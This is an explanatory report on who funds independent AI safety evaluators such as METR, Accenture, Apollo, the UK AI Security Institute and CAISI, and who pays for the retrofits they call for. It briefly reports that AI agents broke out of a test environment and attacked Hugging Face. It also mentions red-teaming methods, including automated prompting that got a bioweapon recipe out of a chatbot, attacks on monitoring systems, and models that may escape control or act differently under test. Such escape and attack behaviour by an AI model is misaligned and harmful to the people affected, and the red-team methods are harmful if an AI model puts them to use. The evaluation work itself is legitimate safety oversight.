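# Who pays for independent AI safety evaluators and the retrofits they call for

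## What has to be paid for, and who can be made to pay?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone build a biological weapon, and for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody asked for. An independent evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. Most are small nonprofits, some are government institutes, and a few are commercial firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the nonprofits and institutes together employ only a few hundred people on this work, and that evaluators generally rely on donations and payments from developers.

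In September 2026 the largest American developers made a voluntary pledge at the White House to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), nobody had yet settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access to give them or how they would report.

### Testing a model, auditing a company, working inside one

Evaluators' most common job is testing a model by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, sorted outside work by purpose. Outsiders may confirm the developer's results by re-running its tests or checking its reasoning, probe the model with their own methods, including attempts to break its safeguards, or lend expertise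 the developer lacks. Lending expertise is closer to consultancy than to checking, and there seems to be little reason the developer shouldn't pay for it. The argument over money is about outsiders whose job is to confirm or contradict the developer's claims.

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, done to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. They want auditors to look at the whole company because a model can do well in tests even if thieves could steal it, staff are using a more dangerous one that the public never sees, or managers are pressing the safety team to sign off early. As of January 2026 they knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

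An embedded evaluator is an independent evaluator who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists as advantages that evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reported that Anthropic has compared this to bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is weakest on money and authority, since a bank examiner answers to the regulator and the bank cannot refuse to have one.

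One organisation can do several of these jobs. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit, has tested models before release, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and run three-week exercises in which its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents.

Those exercises found new vulnerabilities in monitoring systems that were already running. Fixing one is a retrofit, meaning a change to a system or facility already in use to meet a later safety rule or finding. Developers can schedule time for fixes before release because they expect to test, fix and test again. A retrofit comes when customers may already depend on the system. It can mean adding a filter, retraining the model, or taking a product off the market while engineers work on it.

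### The costs

Evaluators' salaries are the obvious cost. The work requires people who understand both frontier models and a subject such as pathogens, and few do. Somebody must also write the tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate job that a government, its contractors, grant-funded outsiders or the AI companies could do. One party could therefore pay for designing a test and another for running it.

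Computing also costs money. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fully re-running a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power. An evaluator that has to pay list price for computing will run fewer tests than one that gets it free.

Secure access costs both sides money. The developer provides laptops, rooms and accounts, and the evaluator needs security strong enough to protect confidential material. A small nonprofit that holds such material from several rival developers is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

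An evaluation also takes up the developer's staff time, which appears on no invoice. METR's review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025 drew on existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees, all of which took Anthropic's staff time to provide.

A government that relies on private evaluators also has to supervise them. Some proposals would have it license or designate them as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of listed companies. The new body would need its own staff and budget.

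Retrofits are the hardest cost to foresee, because nobody can price a repair before auditors have found the fault.

### The possible payers

In the developer-funded model, the simplest arrangement, the company under review pays its reviewer directly, as Anthropic pays Accenture. In the regulator-funded model, a public body pays from taxes or from fees it collects. Charging fees that cover the cost of overseeing the companies is called cost recovery. Donors can also fund evaluators. METR relies on them and says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. A pooled fund would collect money from several companies and pay evaluators through a body that none of the companies controls. An insurer might also pay for an evaluation before agreeing to cover a developer. Brundage and colleagues see some promise in this because an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk, but they recommend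 no payment model because they consider the evidence too thin.

Regulators' fees, contributions to a pooled fund and insurance premiums would all come largely out of developers' revenue, so the ultimate payers are developers, taxpayers and donors. A legislature can charge developers fees or require them to insure themselves, and it can tax the public, but it cannot make donors such as foundations start or continue giving.

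### Four questions inside "who pays?"

"Who pays?" may mean who pays the evaluator directly, who chooses the evaluator, who controls access and publication, or who ultimately bears the cost. These can be four different parties.

Donors pay METR's staff, so Anthropic pays no fee for METR's work there, but METR still depends a good deal on the company. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out their reviews, a point experts raised in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also supplies the METR team's hardware and office space, and withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies because it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products without paying for all the computing.

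People who call for independence mean different things by it. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes a September 2026 letter in which more than 100 AI researchers set out minimum conditions: frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. A flat fee from the developer would seem to meet these conditions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is stricter in one respect, since it asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that got most of its income from one developer's flat fees could meet the researchers' minimum but fail Anthropic's condition.

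Control over access to a model can matter more than the size of the evaluator's fee. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors who succeeded had the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its training data. The team that failed could only query the model, which is all that most outside auditors can do. Access also includes time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. A bigger salary budget might have let SecureBio assign more people, but it would not have given them more days with the model.

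Publication rights vary just as much, and who pays does not determine them. At Anthropic, evaluators in the lowest of three tiers, including SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish, but METR, in the highest tier, does not. Anthropic can still demand redactions from METR within narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks a redaction is unjustified. OpenAI supports assessors in publishing detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy.

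Economists use the term incidence for who bears a cost in the end. A developer that pays for an audit may pass the cost on to customers by raising its prices, but if competition prevents that, its shareholders bear it. Cost-shifting means moving the cost of a safety duty to someone else, whether through higher prices, a contract or a law. It can happen under any of the payment models and need not affect the evaluator.

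### Three ways for a rule to be unclear

Sometimes no one has a duty to pay. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law required outside evaluation of AI models, and the White House pledge did not change that. A developer that dislikes the cost can stop paying or never start, so naming a payer would achieve little until someone creates that duty.

Some rules impose a duty without naming who pays for it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to this. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that signs is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act and must undergo outside evaluation so far as it can find qualified assessors, as Brundage and colleagues explain. When no payer is named, the cost tends to fall on whoever holds the duty. If lawmakers give the holder no money for it, the duty is an unfunded mandate, which can happen to a public agency told to inspect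 developers as easily as to a small company told to hire an auditor.

In the remaining case, the rule specifies who pays but not how much. A statute might order developers to meet "the reasonable cost" of a yearly audit, but that cost depends on how thorough the audit must be. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, each costing more than the last because auditors take less on trust and check more themselves. Until someone sets the level, the developer cannot budget and the evaluator doesn't know how many people to hire. A fee schedule, an hourly rate or a cap would solve this problem, but none of them would help where nobody has a duty to pay.

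### One invented audit, paid for in two ways

Suppose a law requires a developer to undergo one audit, which finds a fault that needs a retrofit. In the first arrangement, the developer hires and pays the evaluator. In the second, a regulator hires and pays the evaluator, then recovers its costs from the developer through a fee. The figures below are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Cost | Amount | Who pays first if the developer funds the audit | Who pays first if the regulator funds it |
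|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' salaries | $2.0 million | Developer | Regulator |
| Computing | $1.0 million | Developer | Regulator |
| Secure access | $0.4 million | Developer | Developer |
| Developer's staff time | $0.6 million | Developer | Developer |
| Supervision of the evaluator | $0.2 million | Regulator, from taxes | Regulator |
| Retrofit | $3.8 million | Developer | Developer |
| Total | $8.0 million | | |

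In the developer-funded arrangement the developer pays $7.8 million and taxpayers pay the $0.2 million for supervision. In the regulator-funded one the regulator first lays out $3.2 million, for salaries, computing and supervision, and then charges the developer a fee of the same amount. With the $4.8 million that it pays directly, the developer is now out of pocket by $8.0 million, about 2.6% more than before. (A real regulator would also have to cover the cost of choosing an evaluator and collecting the fee.)

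A developer that hires its own evaluator can respond to a harsh report by looking for a gentler one next time. When the regulator does the hiring, it becomes the client and decides whether to hire the evaluator again. This protects the evaluator because the regulator has the power to choose, and only incidentally because of who pays. If the regulator merely reimbursed whichever evaluator the developer picked, the developer would in effect still be the client. An evaluator picked by the regulator but paid by the developer would have most of the same protection, though it might still have to press the developer for payment.

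Much stays the same when the public body pays the evaluator. The developer's engineers spend the same hours answering questions, and the developer still pays for the retrofit, which is nearly half the total cost. Unless the law also grants a right of access, the developer can still refuse to hand over the model's weights, leaving the regulator's evaluator no better informed. The choice of arrangement also has little effect on who ultimately bears the cost. If the developer can recover half its costs through higher prices, its customers bear $3.9 million in the first arrangement and $4.0 million in the second.

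Replacing the fee with general taxation would shift far more money. Taxpayers would then pay $3.2 million and the developer $4.8 million, while the same regulator would hire the same evaluator on the same terms.

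## Who pays for outside evaluators at AI developers today?

Developers and donors fund outside evaluation of frontier models, apart from the testing that governments do themselves. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Donors pay METR's staff, who work at both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI offers to pay every outside evaluator it works with, but some decline. Developers also support evaluators in kind, mainly with free computing and access to unreleased models.

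### Anthropic's deal with Accenture

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Six days later Anthropic named Accenture as the first. Staff from Faculty, a British AI company whose purchase Accenture announced in January, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, partly by trying to make the models misbehave. eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026) reported at the time of the announcement that Faculty had more than 400 AI specialists and already worked on safety with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

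Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's embedded evaluation work. AFP reported that Anthropic said it was doing so because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The deal is not exclusive, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Accenture may evaluate other developers and Anthropic may bring in other evaluators.

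Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but that is not the price of the evaluation, and neither company gave a figure for what Anthropic will pay Accenture. Anthropic described the money as going into "building capacity in this area", while Accenture described it more loosely as investment in AI safety, which could include research that Anthropic would have paid for anyway. Spread evenly, each company's pledge comes to $200 million a year, about 0.3% of the roughly $70 billion that Accenture took in during its 2025 financial year.

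The main objection to the deal concerns Accenture's other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and a new joint product for companies' technology chiefs. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Anthropic told TechInformed was its largest deployment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out the overlap the day after the evaluation deal. Accenture buys Claude, helps sell it, and is now paid to look for its faults. A damaging finding could cost Accenture far more in lost Claude business than it earns from the evaluation.

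On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published the open letter on minimum conditions for independence. Accenture's direct fee seems to meet the letter's condition on payment, provided it doesn't depend on the findings. The Claude partnership clearly seems to break another condition, that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers. Whether the partnership is "significant" is arguable, because Accenture has about 9,000 clients and its Claude work may be a small part of its revenue. But Anthropic in effect called Accenture one of its most important customers, and the people at Accenture who sell Claude will care about a bad report whatever share of the firm's revenue they bring in.

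Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as a qualification, because a firm that installs AI for businesses and governments knows how people use it. This has some merit, since a laboratory that only runs tests may well miss faults that appear when a model is connected to a bank's payment system. Accenture is also large enough to survive losing Anthropic's evaluation fee more easily than a small firm could. But it still has a conflict of interest because it sells Anthropic's models. A developer could get the same knowledge from a consultancy that doesn't sell its models, or keep Accenture as an adviser and have someone else judge whether the models are safe.

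### METR and its donors

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR in 2022 as part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. RAND (2024), an American research institute, announced in October 2024 that it and METR would share about $38 million from the Audacious Project, a group of donors that the conference organiser TED brings together. The money was for developing tests of dangerous abilities and running them on new models before release.

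A year later, METR (2025) asked for more funding and said it could usefully spend around $5 million on each of its main lines of work in 2026. It has since raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. At $5 million each, that would support about 14 lines of work for a year, though donors may spread their commitments over several years.

Hiring may now constrain METR more than money does. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR has six people at Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He argues that they would spend most of their time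 keeping up with the internal documents and that something would go unreviewed. Krell still prefers the arrangement to having none, and would judge it by whether the team grows as the models become more capable.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That addresses direct payment, but a donor can own shares in a developer without working there, and financial records don't show friendships or shared beliefs.

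A second complaint suggests the opposite bias. Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials distrusted evaluators because many have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its supporters want AI development to slow down. One would expect METR to go easy on Anthropic if it is too close to the company, but to exaggerate the dangers if it is ideologically opposed to fast AI development. Both biases could exist at METR, in different people or in the same people on different questions. But evidence for one is not evidence for the other, so critics should say which they mean.

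Relying on a few donors is also risky because they may stop giving. itbb's *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies ways to keep AI systems under control. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop is probably less alarming than it looks, because American charities often record multi-year grants in the year the donor promises them, and Redwood had reserves to spend. Still, an organisation whose income can nearly disappear for a year has to plan around the decisions of very few donors.

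The largest of those donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. itbb estimates that Coefficient Giving provides 30 to 40% of all tracked money for AI safety research. This estimate deserves caution because itbb gives the same total, $336 million, for the funder's spending on AI safety since 2017 and its spending on all causes since 2011. The funder's personal links to Anthropic are better established. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. itbb found no evidence that his job has influenced any grant, and describes METR as having deliberately moved away from Coefficient Giving's money.

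Donors' money may become harder to distinguish from developers' money. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If some of that reaches foundations that support evaluators, an evaluator that accepts no money from Anthropic could still depend partly on Anthropic's share price for its funding. METR's rule against money from executives would block a direct gift, but METR would need another rule to cover money that passes through a foundation first.

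### Free computing as payment in kind

METR accepts no fee, but AI companies have given it access to models and free tokens, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Tokens are the small pieces of text that developers count to measure and bill model use. METR uses the free tokens for evaluations and for its own research and engineering.

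OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists credits for using the company's models as a form of compensation, alongside cash. By that definition, an evaluator that takes free tokens is being compensated. METR's claim to accept no compensation is true only if compensation means money.

It makes sense to judge free tokens by their use. An evaluator testing a developer's model has to run it many thousands of times. If METR paid the normal price, its donors would be paying Anthropic for the chance to check Anthropic's work, which seems absurd. A developer that provides free tokens for this purpose is bearing part of the cost of its own evaluation. Tokens for METR's other research are more like a gift, because METR would lose something of value if the developer withdrew them, even after the evaluation had ended.

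Free tokens could be worth a lot. OpenAI's own researchers use an average of around $600 worth of tokens a day each, and some use more than $7,000 worth, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Over 250 working days, six evaluators would use $900,000 worth at $600 a day each, or $10.5 million worth at $7,000. Nobody has published METR's usage, and these prices include the developer's profit margin, so the tokens would cost the developer less. An evaluator could greatly reduce the problem by publishing the value of what it receives and buying the tokens it needs for unrelated work.

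Few evaluators can turn down both money and credits from developers. A for-profit evaluator such as Vals AI depends on customers and investors, and developers are among its likely customers. METR can refuse fees because it has generous donors, so its policy would be hard to apply across the industry.

### What Anthropic lets evaluators see and publish

The three tiers into which Anthropic sorts its evaluators differ in access as well as in publication rights, as Reuters described in October 2026.

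| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute in public |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier |

SecureBio is in the first tier. After a pilot review of an earlier risk report, it is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. This is a reasonable way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable, since Anthropic will decide whether to expand its role after seeing how it conducts the review.

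According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. Anthropic's other partnerships, including the one with Faculty, were at an early stage in October and came with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty, which Anthropic paid, therefore had less freedom at that point than METR, which was paid by donors.

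METR had to negotiate for its terms. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. It also reported that Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. The day before Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about limits on access. Being able to pay its own way probably helped METR, because it could have ended the talks without losing a fee, although it would have lost the access.

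### A report with most of the key evidence missing

METR's report of 5 November 2026 is the best available test of how far donors' money can make an evaluator independent. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The company gave METR data on training, computing and unreleased models, and let it interview employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that number.

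Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. As a result, the public has to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal, as METR itself said (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). For example, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the obstacles to progress, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so readers cannot check METR's reasoning. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the work.

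Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive. He also argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument, and it would apply just as well if taxpayers had paid for the report. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would have every reason to make the same argument, and outsiders cannot tell whether the motive is safety or protecting that lead without seeing the redacted material.

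METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it could reveal whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It listed the important evidence in a table showing what it could and could not discuss, according to a German version of its statement in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

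METR's report that Anthropic's technology was accelerating towards dangerous abilities is weak evidence that METR will stand up to the company. The report might have seemed unwelcome, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, but Amodei had been warning about the pace of AI progress himself, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A finding that Anthropic had broken one of its safety commitments would be a harder test.

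The case also shows why the source of money still matters when the developer controls access. If METR could publish all its evidence, other researchers could check it and would care less about who paid. Because most of the key evidence is unpublished, readers can rely only on METR's reputation. A fee from Anthropic would have damaged that reputation, so funding from donors made METR's conclusion more believable.

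Future redactions may be narrower. McCandlish noted that this study began well before the embedded evaluator programme and is separate from it. Under the terms announced in October, Anthropic can redact only within fixed categories, a tighter limit than "any non-public information". The effect will depend largely on how broadly Anthropic interprets those categories. They include model architecture, and many of the facts that explain rapid progress are closely related to it.

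### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The blogger thezvi collected the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
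|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months; restricted contact with staff |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run; a second study of monitoring still needs an agreement on scope |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no publication of results on internal-only models |
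| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with the tools and computing they need, but it is much less clear who pays their staff. OpenAI's general policy, from November 2025, is to offer all outside assessors compensation that never depends on the results. METR declines the money. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement has separate headings for conflicts of interest, dispute resolution and publication, but none for payment.

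Contracts can keep fees secret. One of the sample clauses that OpenAI published in 2025 makes the terms of the agreement confidential. An evaluator that signed it could not reveal its fee without permission, so readers of its report could not judge whether the fee was large enough to matter. Another clause requires OpenAI's written approval before the evaluator publishes anything from the work, though several evaluators have published after OpenAI's review. The Apollo agreement is better on this point. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

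Goodfire's arrangement differs from the others. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down. It's fine for a developer to pay for expert help, but it would be a problem if OpenAI counted that help as independent checking.

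Critics have focused on access. OpenAI approves individual members of some assessors' teams and decides which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

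OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. These are fair points about a pilot, but they don't explain why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier. None of the listed terms gives assessors access resembling an ordinary employee's.

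OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees has intensified the dispute. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. All three have since accused OpenAI of retreating from Altman's promise. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company, even though Altman had already promised far more.

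Outsiders can't easily know whether OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, and a company has to be able to punish real leaks. But even if OpenAI was entirely justified, thezvi's worry that the dismissals will make other employees cautious seems right, because those employees have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with evaluators. A larger budget can't replace the help Von Arx described, in which employees tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed.

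### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the September pledge with President Trump at the White House on the 29th. The two-page accord has four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator is then to assess the controls, and an independent board committee is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

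Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

The four commitments, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quoted at length, contain nothing about who pays the external evaluator. They set no minimum budget and no rule on other business between evaluator and developer. The auditor's reports go to the board and need not be made public. The accord is a little clearer on retrofits. Each company accepts responsibility for developing its technology safely, and its internal team and board committee must ensure that it fixes faults, so the company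 would presumably pay for the repairs.

The accord leaves open who pays, which has already had an odd result. OpenAI described its embedded assessments as supporting its commitments under the accord, and METR's study is one of those assessments. METR takes no fee, so its donors are paying for part of the work that helps OpenAI keep its commitments. The donors may be happy with that, since they want the work done independently. But OpenAI is worth hundreds of billions of dollars and can clearly afford the salaries, and the money donors spend there is not available for research that no company would fund.

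In December 2026, the accord's signatories agreed to "hire an external auditor" by 31 December and to aim for a meeting of the independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The word "hire" suggests that the White House expects companies to pay, though it doesn't specify the amount or the terms.

For Google, Meta and xAI, these dates are the most specific commitment so far. Google and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, had already taken part in a METR risk assessment in 2026. METR could in principle do more of this work with its donors' money, but it is short of staff and already has teams to support at two developers. Most of the remaining work will probably go to commercial firms that the developers choose and pay.

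## What do governments pay for themselves?

Some governments employ their own evaluators and pay them from general taxation, so the work doesn't need fees from developers or gifts from donors. Britain and the United States both have such a body, but neither can force a developer to cooperate. The European Union's AI Office can, though it has turned to contractors for help with testing.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

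The UK's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding (about $88 million) and more than 100 technical staff. Its funding is fairly secure by government standards. In June 2025 ministers set aside £240 million for it in a multi-year plan, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury announced this as a single sum, which would raise the institute's yearly budget by about 60% if spread over three years.

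Much of the institute's work is attacking models. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It also studies whether models can manipulate people, copy themselves or escape control, and whether they behave differently when they recognise a test.

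Developers choose whether to give the institute their models before release, and so far they have been fairly generous. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model, and it released findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Developers benefit from cooperating because experts test their models' defenses for free, and they can then fix the weaknesses found. They might be much less willing to cooperate if a finding threatened to delay a valuable product.

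The institute says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches", while The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers are not told how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety methods but keep the training secret. Narayan (2026), the minister responsible, promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary", which does not commit the government to a duty to cooperate.

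The institute has priority use of public computers in a programme worth more than £1.5 billion. These are useful for its own research and for models that anyone can download, but less so for Claude or ChatGPT, which run on computers that the developers control. Developers contribute in kind when they give early access to their models, but it is unclear who pays to run the tests.

Under the October Budget package, OpenAI and Anthropic will give a much larger gift to a different public body, the new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from them and £100 million from taxpayers. It will use AI to detect biological threats, so the conflict of interest seems mild. If the AI Security Institute took credits on that scale, they would be worth three times its yearly budget, and it would have a larger version of METR's problem with free tokens.

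### The American centre

The American body was the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump. By November 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science.

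Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, for a total of about $15 million a year. Almost everyone who has looked at this budget thinks it is too small, but their estimates of what CAISI needs differ widely. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated the cost of the tasks that the administration's AI plan gives to CAISI. The administration's request is in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Representative Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill to make CAISI permanent.

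| Yearly budget for CAISI | Amount |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | $10 million |
| The same, plus half of the loan | $15 million |
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited centre | $26 million |
| The administration's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped centre | $84 million |
| Obernolte's own view of what it needs | About $100 million |

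Obernolte's bill stops at $20 million because of a House rule about spending ceilings, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. NIST could also move money to CAISI internally. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) reports that Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI in 2026, and CAISI's $10 million is less than a fifth of that. But NIST has little to spare. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the budget request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million and increase funding only for CAISI, and that the House's version would cut the programmes slightly further.

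Transformer estimates that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI has about 30 people. The administration's request would add 34 posts, roughly doubling CAISI's staff. The new evaluation scientists would earn $143,913 or $169,279, depending on grade. At the British institute, staff below senior leadership earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), so the United States, where most frontier developers are based, plans to pay its testers less than Britain does.

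CAISI tests whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, and it analyses Chinese models. Like the British institute, it depends on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would also give CAISI models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement was gone from the department's website within a week.

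### How CAISI stopped publishing

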